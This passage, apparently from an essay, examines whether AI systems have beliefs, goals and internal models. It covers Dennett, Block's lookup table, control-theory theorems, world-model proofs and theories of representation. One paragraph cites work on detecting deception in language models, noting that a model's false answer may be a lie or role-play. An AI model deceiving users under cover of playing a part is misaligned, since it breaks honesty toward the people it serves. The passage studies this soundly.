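They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, stood for the model's degree of belief about the case, and that it affected each decision as follows:

log-odds of taking the action = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Because *β* must be positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely, and *α* helps set the point at which the model switches from no to yes. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

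For the most capable models, the predictions ordered roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, so the models' answers seemed to vary along one dimension.

Smolin and Wilder also put the same choice in different words. In one version, the model was told to act if the probability was above a third. In another, it was told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, it was offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. The bet gains points on average when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than zero, which again means a probability above a third. Weaker models often bet only when their confidence was higher than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models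 compared on this point, showed little sign of the problem.

These results are good evidence that strong models have beliefs in Dennett's sense, at least about yes-or-no questions. They provide much less evidence about goals, because the questions involved one-off decisions and many of them specified what the model should value. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

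It is also unclear what entity would hold the beliefs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the models' probabilities was associated with which line of reasoning they had followed. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the underlying model. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has genuine beliefs and desires.

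*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach but warns that language models are harder to interpret than people or animals. What they seem to believe changes easily with context, and they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If a prompt describes a spy and the model then gives a false answer, it may be lying or just playing the spy.

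Some researchers also want evidence about a system's internal workings. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a rival approach that looks for underlying representations that could make up a model's beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. A thought experiment from 1981 shows why evidence from behaviour alone might not be enough.

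### Block's lookup table

When MacKay lectured in 1952, H. Martyn Cundy commented that imitating a person need not require anything very elaborate, since one could record everything from a real person's life and play it back. MacKay replied that behaviour includes dialogue, and that if Cundy asked such a machine a question, it would give him a recorded answer to a different question.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that avoids this problem because it has a recorded answer to everything. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints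 its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it made a clever pun, one of the programmers had thought of it. He believed that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had designed it.

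The table supports MacKay's claim about tests almost trivially, since the list of acceptable conversations is both the test and the machine that passes it. But MacKay did not say that passing proves a machine has a mind, and he allowed for tests of internal activity, which this machine would fail.

Block's machine is a bigger problem for Dennett's position. We could predict much of what the machine would say by ascribing Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires to it, so by his definition it would seem to be a true believer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a related argument about language models. If a long conversation convinces us that an unknown partner has desires, interests and a coherent view of the world, we have plausible grounds for thinking it has a mind. A conversation with Block's machine would give us the same grounds.

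### Whether such a machine could exist

The obvious reply is that the table would be too big. Take MacKay's vocabulary of 5,000 words and consider only sequences of 20 words, about the length of one longish sentence:

5,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁴

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a table of 22-word sequences would need more entries than that. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but even the meaningful ones become too numerous as conversations get longer. Block supposed that there were 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how much information space and time can hold and transmit, and reports in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a machine relying on memory alone could keep up a conversation for no more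 than a few seconds.

Block answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a concept means. He also suggested, less seriously, that if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside a head.

Dennett raised the objection about size with Block at a conference in 1978. Dennett favoured defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by some method that avoids this explosion in the resources needed. Block replied that this definition conceded his point, because it included a condition on what happens inside the machine. Block's reply seems right, but the argument about size still matters for any machine we might meet, because it makes behaviour good evidence about what happens inside. If a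 machine can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever we choose, it is not looking up whole conversations in a table.

Dennett drew a stronger conclusion about the brain, which is finite and compact but can go on learning new words and theories almost without limit. He thought it must use an economical, extensible system of representation, perhaps one resembling a language, and summed up the case for a language-like system as "what else could it be?" As he admitted, this is a reason to investigate the idea but not a proof, because ruling out the table does not show what the brain uses instead.

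Other critics deny that the table shows what Block thought it did. According to *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in how it produces that behaviour. One apparent gap is that a finished table could not discuss this morning's news. Block replied that Robinson Crusoe was intelligent and couldn't discuss it either.

*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects to having programmers write the table. If thinking people act out all the replies in advance, we should not be surprised to find intelligence in the machine's conversation, and we should credit it to them. The paper therefore requires that the table come about in some other way. Block had considered a table that arose by cosmic accident, without programmers, and thought it would be just as unintelligent, because it would still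 do almost nothing with its input.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure of this lack of internal work. For a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each, it defines "intelligence density" as log₂ *m* divided by *mb*. A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and the score falls as the table grows. A table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would score about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The low score captures what is odd about Block's machine, but someone who thinks only behaviour matters has no reason to accept the definition.

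Language models are far too small to be tables of this kind. One with a hundred billion parameters contains fewer numbers than MacKay's typewriter would need to look back just two words. But a model can still have memorised particular answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites evidence that large models can store individual examples from their training data, and compares lookup to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give 13 × 12. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair one ten-digit number with another, so a machine that can multiply any such pair must be using a method, such as the one children learn at school, which fits on a single page.

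## The view that flexible pursuit of goals requires an internal model

The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that brains predict the results of actions by running a small model of events. An animal or machine could use a general method like this in a new situation, in the same way that people can use long multiplication on numbers nobody has multiplied before.

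Craik divided prediction into three steps. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train. She first translates the girders and the train into numbers or other symbols. She then reasons from those symbols to new ones, such as a figure for the strain on each girder. Finally, she translates the new symbols back into something physical, for example by building the bridge to her design. She learns much the same as she would by building a bridge haphazardly and sending a train across it, but without risking the bridge or the train.

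Some machines go through the same steps. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it added oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the tide. Suppose the moon raises and lowers the sea by 3 metres and the sun by 1 metre. When the two peaks coincide, high tide is 4 metres above average. About a week later, when they oppose each other, it is only 2 metres above. Pulleys that move in those proportions will reproduce this pattern for dates years ahead. For Craik, the machine was a model because it had a "similar relation-structure" to the tide, meaning that it worked the same way in the respects that mattered. He expected every such model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from what it imitates.

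A model is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing. The designers of the *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank because nobody could afford to experiment with full-sized liners. Craik thought that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could likewise try out alternatives in its head and react to dangers before they arose. Ashby's homeostat could not do this and had to try out every setting for real.

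Craik called this a hypothesis and admitted that there was little physiological evidence for it. His main argument was that modelling works, and that the physical sciences offered no other familiar way to predict events. This is a good reason to look for models in the brain, but it does not show which tasks, if any, require one.

### The good regulator theorem

Ashby himself later argued that successful regulation makes a model unavoidable. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to turn Craik's kind of suggestion into a theorem. They considered a system in which various events occur, a regulator that responds with actions, and an outcome that depends on both. Take a house in which the weather and the heater together determine the temperature indoors, in degrees Celsius:

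| Weather | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Cool | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Mild | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The theorem rests on several assumptions. Each kind of weather occurs with a fixed frequency, or one that changes only slowly. The probability of each action, given each kind of weather, completely describes the regulator's behaviour. Success means making the outcomes as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measured by their entropy:

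*H* = −(sum over outcomes of *p* × log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, whatever that outcome is, so by this measure a regulator that kept a house at a constant 5 degrees would succeed completely. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the regulators that achieve the minimum entropy.

To prove this, suppose that on cool days the regulator sometimes sets the heater to low and sometimes to high, so that the house is at 20 degrees on 60 per cent of all days and at 25 on the other 40 per cent. The entropy of the temperature is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator chose low more often, making the split 70 to 30, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. A regulator that minimises this entropy therefore never lets the same weather lead to two different temperatures. Two actions might lead to the same temperature, and alternating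 between them would do no harm, but the simplest regulator uses only one action for each kind of weather. In this house, it sets the heater to high in cold weather, low in cool weather and off in mild weather.

Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean a mapping from the states of the system to the actions of the regulator, such as a list that gives a heater setting for each kind of weather. This mapping does not predict the weather or describe how a house loses heat. The regulator need not store anything either, since a direct linkage from an outdoor thermometer to the heater would do. The mapping may even give the same action for every state. A heater stuck on low would count as a model of the weather if the house were so well insulated that the low setting kept it at 20 degrees in all weather.

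Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the title of Conant and Ashby's paper also overstates its result. The proof shows that good regulators that are not models are unnecessarily complex, but not that every good regulator is a model.

Conant and Ashby recognised that the word "model" was hard to define. They considered examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map on which only the connections are accurate, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They remarked that one could seemingly make almost any claim about what counts as a model true by adjusting the definitions. Yet they concluded that there was no longer any question whether the brain models its environment, because "it must". The theorem supports this conclusion, which resembles Craik's proposal, only in a sense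 of "model" that also applies to the stuck heater.

Something closer to prediction is useful for countering a disturbance before it causes an error. A thermostat responds to error, so it can act only after the temperature has drifted, but a cow can respond sooner. If someone blows ice-cold air past a cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its skin senses the cold and its body starts producing heat in advance. This response has to suit an effect that has not happened yet, but a fixed reflex could produce it if evolution had matched the reflex to the usual effects of cold air.

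### The internal model principle

A stronger result comes from control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to design autopilots and similar devices. In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published what they called the internal model principle. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes a boat 10 degrees off course, and an autopilot adds a correction:

error = push of the wind + correction

A proportional controller makes its correction a fixed multiple of the error. With a gain of 4, the correction is −4 times the error, so the error settles where it equals 10 − (4 × error). This gives an error of 2 and a correction of −8. A higher gain would shrink the error but never remove it, because with no error there would be no correction and the wind would push the boat off course again.

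An integrating controller keeps a running total. At each step, it changes its stored value by some fraction of the error, here a half, and uses the stored value as the correction:

new stored value = old stored value − 0.5 × error

| Step | Stored value | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −8.75 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | −10 | 0 |

The stored value stops changing only when the error is zero, and it then equals the negative of the disturbance. An engineer could therefore read the force of the wind from the controller's memory, even though the controller has no wind gauge.

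The principle applies to more than this one number. A steady wind's next value is the same as its present one, and once the error is gone, the stored value follows the same rule. If the push of the wind instead grew by 1 degree at every step, the stored value would have to fall by 1 at every step, which it can do only if an error of 2 remains. To remove this error, the controller needs a second stored number that tracks how fast the push is growing. Similarly, to cancel waves that push the boat to and fro, it needs an internal oscillation with the same period. Wonham (2018) states the principle informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, writing that a good controller contains a model of its "outside world", meaning whatever generates the signals it has to deal with.

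A correction fixed at −10 in the factory works only until something changes. If the rudder wears and produces only 80 per cent of the intended effect, the fixed correction cancels only 8 of the 10 degrees, whereas the integrating controller continues to −12.5 and removes the whole error. Francis and Wonham proved that if a linear system is to keep eliminating the error despite small changes in its parameters, its controller must receive feedback about the quantity it regulates and must contain a copy of the disturbance's dynamics.

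Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, give a general definition of a model that fits this case. There must be a way of translating states of the outside system into states of the model, so that

translation of (next outside state) = next model state after (translation of present outside state)

In the boat, a push of 10 maps to a stored value of −10. One step later both values are unchanged, so the equation holds. Conant and Ashby's mapping did not have to meet a condition about the next step.

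The integrating controller therefore has an internal model in a fairly demanding sense. The model's structure mirrors how the wind behaves, and the controller uses it to steer. The model can also be out of date, since a sudden drop in the wind's push from 10 to 4 leaves the boat 6 degrees off on the other side until the stored value adjusts. The worn rudder makes it harder to say what the stored value represents. A value of −12.5 would be inaccurate as a measure of a push of 10, but it is the correction the boat needs.

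The model is also very narrow, covering only the disturbance. The autopilot has no model of the harbour, or of what would happen if the boat turned round. Baltieri and colleagues note that biologists apply the principle to organisms as simple as bacteria. They also find one assumption in a later, more abstract version of the theorem difficult to motivate. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), engineers can build controllers with internal models for nonlinear systems if certain conditions hold. Such a construction shows that a model is enough for the task, but not that the task requires one.

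### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues redefined what it means to have a model so that they could prove a result about every good regulator, including machines that seem to have no model. On their definition, an agent has a model if an observer can treat its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and if those beliefs change as a reasonable person's would when new information comes in.

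The autopilot shows how this works. The observer first decides that its goal is to have no error. For each stored value, the observer then lists the winds with which the boat could stay on course indefinitely. For a stored value of −10 the list contains only a push of 10 degrees, so the observer can interpret that state as the belief that the wind's push is 10. In general,

beliefs in state *x* = all outside states *y* such that the pair (*x*, *y*) is in *R*

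where *R* is a set of joint states of the agent and its surroundings. The goal must hold throughout *R*, and once the two are in *R* they must never leave it. If such a set exists, the agent is a good regulator by Virgo and colleagues' definition. They proved that every good regulator has an interpretation of this kind.

The theorem even applies to a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so an observer can ascribe to it only an unchanging belief, which amounts to "the door is in a position from which it will stay open". Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and do not think we need to take it seriously. The autopilot falls between the doorstop and their contrasting example, a detective whose internal state changes with each clue and rules out suspects.

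This is a formal version of Dennett's intentional stance, but it also shows that "every good regulator has a model" can be true and still give us little information about the regulator. Virgo and colleagues say the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that a designer must begin by building a model.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

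In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what must be true of an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals, some of them with many steps, unlike an autopilot that only holds a single course. They presented their theorem as an answer to Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model.

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. At each step, the agent chooses between at least two actions, and it must be able to get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The probability that a given action in one state leads to another doesn't change over time. They define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities with limited error, which someone could use to simulate the environment.

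A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may also have to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine by a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

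The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which means that its next action depends on both its goal and what has happened so far. The policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action. Richens and colleagues do not require perfect performance. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must satisfy

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − *δ*) × best possible chance of success

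A regret bound limits how far an agent's success rate may fall below that of the best possible policy, as a fraction *δ* of the best policy's rate. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and *δ* is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The agent may have any internal design and any training history.

The theorem states that anyone who knows such a policy can calculate an estimate of each probability *P* with an error of at most

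√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 for goals of depth 21 and about 0.015 for goals of depth 2,001. The bound shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, as long as *δ* is less than 1. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have a policy that contains accurate information about its environment, provided it does well enough at very long goals compared with the best possible policy.

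The bound is less informative for rare events. With goals of depth 21 and the same *δ*, the error bound for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.01, ten times the probability. An agent can meet the required standard even if its policy does not distinguish that event from an impossible one.

The result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for goals that must be met immediately after the first action puts no limits on any of the probabilities. Suppose one lever opens a door with a probability of 0.7 and another with a probability of 0.4. The agent pulls the first lever, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, and it might do the same if they were equal, since either choice would then be perfect. Its choices therefore show at most which lever is better, and neither probability can be worked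 out from them.

The theorem applies to agents more like the driver described earlier, who can find a way through a town whichever bridges close. Walter's tortoises and Brooks's can-collecting robot do not come close to meeting its conditions, so they do not contradict it.

### How choices reveal a probability

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets about its own future. Suppose pressing a button in a room opens a hatch with probability 0.7. The agent's goal is to return to the room and press the button ten times, finishing with either more than *k* successes or at most *k*. It must commit to one alternative with its first action, for example by turning left for "more than *k*" and right for "at most *k*".

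The chances come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a series of independent attempts:

| *k* | Chance of more than *k* successes | Chance of at most *k* successes | Ideal agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.35 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.62 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.85 | At most 8 |

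An ideal agent switches at *k* = 7, and someone who knew nothing about the hatch could infer from this that it opens about seven times in ten. The agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts it would switch at 70, which narrows the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704. The agent's first action gives the answer, so nobody has to wait while it presses the button. A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, because each attempt takes two steps and the opening move takes one.

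An imperfect agent gives a less exact answer. If *δ* is 0.1, it must still choose "more than 6" when *k* is 6, because 0.35 is well below 0.585, which is nine-tenths of 0.65. If *δ* is 0.5, a chance of 0.35 is good enough, because it exceeds half of 0.65, and the agent could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Longer goals compensate for the lost precision, because with more attempts most values of *k* make one alternative much more likely than the other.

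Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. With the longest goals, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem does not allow. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone. However, these agents had been built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

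### Chance and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases.

For agents that act at random, the extension requires *δ* to be less than a half. An agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the hatch's probability, so a looser standard would admit agents with no information about the hatch. The guarantee is also weaker, since with ten attempts at the hatch and *δ* = 0.1, the bound on the error rises from about 0.15 to 0.34, though it still shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

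The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can move at random and will eventually reach the right room and press the button. The hatch will then open with the usual probability of 0.7, so the agent's chance of more than six successes in ten is 0.65, the same as for an agent that knows where it is. The agent needs to know something about the hatch only when it makes its first choice.

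This depends on the goals referring to the real states of the environment, so that an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, and every state looked the same, even a perfect agent would not need to know any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to succeed quickly, because moving at random would no longer be the best policy.

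Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals for recovering the probabilities, an approach Richens and colleagues had partly anticipated in their experiments. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a hatch opens 70 per cent of the time, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343 and a single failure has a probability of 0.3, so an ideal agent chooses the successes. Four successes in a row have a probability of 0.24, so it chooses the single failure instead. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the hatch's probability of opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

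### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the agent uses the recovered model for anything, such as planning. In the hatch example, the person offering the bets calculates the probability by applying the binomial distribution to the agent's choices, and the agent only has to make those choices. Similarly, a reader can estimate the distances between stations from a railway timetable, but nobody needs those distances to catch a train.

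The gap is wider than the theorem's wording suggests, because the proof requires good performance on only a small set of goals. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With ten bets about each, a list of 20,000 first actions would cover every choice in the procedure. After its first action, the agent could move at random, as in Cifuentes's proof. Such an agent would be a small version of Block's lookup table. An outsider could recover a full world model from it even though the agent itself would never predict anything.

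The list arguably does contain the probability in a clumsy form, since the ten entries about the hatch change from "more than" to "at most" at 7, and the agent acts on those entries. But the agent looks up only one entry at a time, and nothing in it combines them to get 0.7 or uses that figure for any other purpose. In the integrating autopilot, by contrast, the stored value that an engineer could read off also moves the rudder.

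A better argument that an agent uses a model is that no list could cover all the goals a general agent should be able to pursue. Even with only two states and two actions, there are 16 possible sets of state-action pairs to aim for, and so 4,096 sequences of three such sets. A goal can offer any combination of these sequences as alternatives, and the number of combinations has more than 1,200 digits. Many of these goals are equivalent, but an agent of reasonable size that could handle them all would still need some general method. The obvious one is to store the transition probabilities and plan with them. This makes it likely that a very general agent uses something like an internal model, but that conclusion depends on the limits of storage and does not follow from the theorem.

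A representation must also be capable of being wrong, but the theorem covers only agents that do well in their actual environment, so the recovered model is bound to be roughly accurate. If the hatch jams and opens only 40 per cent of the time, but the agent still switches at 7, the theorem does not show that the agent wrongly believes the probability is still 0.7. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for such cases, in which the agent need only do well by the standards of its own model, and the same procedure then recovers that model with its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which someone like Brooks would dispute.

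Part of the disagreement comes from the term "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that researchers use it for many different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. In that broad sense, Richens and colleagues have shown that sufficiently general agents contain world models. They have shown that the necessary information is in the policy, but not that the agent has a structure it can use for prediction or control, which a narrower definition would require.

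The theorem gives researchers a reason to look for an internal model. A neural network computes its policy from its activations, so if the policy contains this information, the network must be able to produce it. To find out whether the network uses a model, researchers need to intervene on it, and they have begun to do this with trained networks.

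## What makes an internal state a representation

People who disagree about purposive machines often disagree first about what counts as a representation. If a state only has to vary with something outside it, every thermostat contains representations, but there may be none if the state must also have a function of its own and be capable of error.

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels in how several sciences use the word "representation". Many computer scientists apply it to any state that carries information. Neuroscientists often also require the information to be useful and in a form that a later stage could read. The signal leaving the eye, for example, contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process it much further before a simple readout could do so. Philosophers, and some neuroscientists, reserve the word for states that the system actually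 uses. An engineer who says a network represents grammar and a philosopher who denies it may therefore agree on every fact about the network and differ only in what they mean by the word. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

"Feature", a common word in research on the insides of networks, causes similar trouble. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a learned dictionary of such directions, or a component of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use it for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. They recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal state that represents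 something, and its content, what that state represents. In a thermostat, the bent strip would be the vehicle and the temperature of the room its content.

### From correlation to function

The weakest test of whether an internal state represents something is whether the two are correlated. Smoke carries information about fire in this way, and a thermometer about temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein note that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. Since a representation can be false, representing must involve more than carrying information in this sense.

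Carrying information is also very easy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, a language model's encoding of a sentence contains exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Finding that information inside the model is therefore not a significant discovery, because the printed sentence contains it too.

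Correlation also fails to settle what a state represents, a difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren explain it with a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents a dog and is wrong when the animal is a horse. But the state correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog", and if that is what it represents, it is accurate in both cases. Any mistake can be redescribed in this way as an accurate report of something more complicated.

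A stricter test is whether the rest of the system uses the information. Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way they are drifting overall. Baker and colleagues point out that many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the direction of particular dots, while only some of them affect the judgement. Under this test, only the states that affect the judgement represent direction. But knowing that a state is used doesn't settle what it represents either. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps to produce the strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether its states represent prey or merely something dark that moves.

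Other philosophers explain representation by shared structure. The dots on a map are arranged like the towns, so a traveller can work out a distance that nobody has marked. Internal states might likewise be related to one another in the same way as the things they represent, as in Craik's tide machine. But a structure can resemble many things it doesn't represent. Four stations in a row on a railway map are in the same order as four successive kings, yet the map represents stations because travellers use it to find them. A resemblance therefore makes internal states a representation only if the system uses that resemblance.

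One recent claim is that large models trained on different data are converging on the structure of reality. The evidence is that when two inputs produce similar activations in one model, they tend to do so in other models too. Landau and Keren object that such agreement does not establish what either model's states are about. They also cite work from 2026 in which many of the reported similarities disappeared once researchers accounted for chance matches, which become more likely as models grow.

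Theories of function address the disjunction problem by explaining why the system has the state. For Dretske, a state can acquire the function of indicating something when learning gives it control of behaviour because of what it indicates. Ruth Millikan gave more weight to whatever uses the state. On her view, its content is the condition that normally had to hold for those uses to succeed. If a state survived because it helped animals deal with dogs, it represents a dog even when a horse triggers it. Nicholas Shea allows representation to rest on either correlation or structural correspondence, provided that internal processes exploit the relation to perform some task. He holds that learning, as well as natural selection, can stabilise such tasks, so his theory can cover trained networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of language models belongs to the same family.

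In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that is awkward for any theory that bases content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate behaves exactly as the man would, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped its states. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that those states have no settled content at first, but holds that they acquire it as the duplicate learns from feedback.

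A random number generator could, in principle, produce the exact weights of a trained network. If content depends on history, the two networks would differ in what their states represent, even though every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. This is a drawback of history-based accounts of content, but it matters little for actual networks, because we know that training produced their weights.

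### The tests as experiments

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns three of the philosophers' requirements into experiments on neural networks. To represent a property, a pattern of activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

A probe tests whether activations carry information about a property by trying to read the property from activations it was not trained on. To test whether the network uses this information, the researcher erases it, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the network performs worse. Erasing the information is hard because nobody knows how the later layers read it, so Harding requires the erasure to work against every plausible probe. She suggests limiting these to simple probes, since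 a complicated one might extract something that the network cannot. The same activations also carry information about other properties, which the erasure can easily damage.

Imagine a small network that has learned to sort photographs of oranges and lemons. Let *c* be 1 for an orange and −1 for a lemon, and let *b* be 1 for a bright background and −1 for a dim one. The network has two internal activations:

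*h₁* = *c* + *b*

*h₂* = *c* − *b*

The network adds its two activations, *h₁* = *c* + *b* and *h₂* = *c* − *b*, and answers "orange" if the total is positive and "lemon" if it is negative. Subtracting *h₂* from *h₁* gives 2*b*, so a probe can recover the background's brightness exactly. To erase the brightness, a researcher can replace both activations with their average, *c*. A cruder intervention is to switch off *h₁*.

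| Photograph | *h₁* | *h₂* | Total | Total with brightness erased | Total with *h₁* switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange, bright | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Orange, dim | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lemon, bright | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Lemon, dim | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Erasing the brightness information does not change how the network sorts fruit, so the network carries this information without using it and, by Harding's criteria, does not represent brightness in this task. Switching off *h₁* leaves the network unable to sort about half of the photographs because *h₁* also carries information about the fruit. Someone who believed *h₁* was "the brightness unit" would wrongly conclude that the network needs information about the background.

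Now suppose someone photographs a lemon in a dim room under an orange lamp. The activations are 0 and 2, the same as for an orange in a dim room, and the network outputs "orange". If the researcher subtracts 2 from each activation, they become −2 and 0 and the output changes to "lemon". If the same correction works for other lemons under that lamp, the researcher has traced a systematic mistake to a particular internal state. Harding's own example is a language model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because one of its states marks "waltzes" as a verb.

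The disjunction problem remains. The state may represent orange light reaching the camera, in which case it was right about the lemon and the mistake came later. Harding avoids this problem by specifying the task in advance. The state is wrong if the task is sorting fruit, but it would be right if the same network sorted lamps by colour.

*Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about what a network represents much less general. It also drops the requirement that error be possible, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the possibility of error as a condition that a good theory of content must meet, not as something that helps to determine content. His view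 seems the better one. We can identify what the lemon state is about mainly from information and use, but if no photograph could count as a mistake, we would have no reason to say that the state was about fruit.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The fruit sorter takes only one step between photograph and answer. For procedures with several steps, researchers use causal abstraction, which compares changes inside a network with matching changes to a simple algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees to explain the method. The puzzle shows two pairs of pictures, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. If the first pair is two diamonds and the second is a smiling face and a frowning one, the answer is no. An obvious algorithm checks the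 first pair, checks the second pair and compares the two results.

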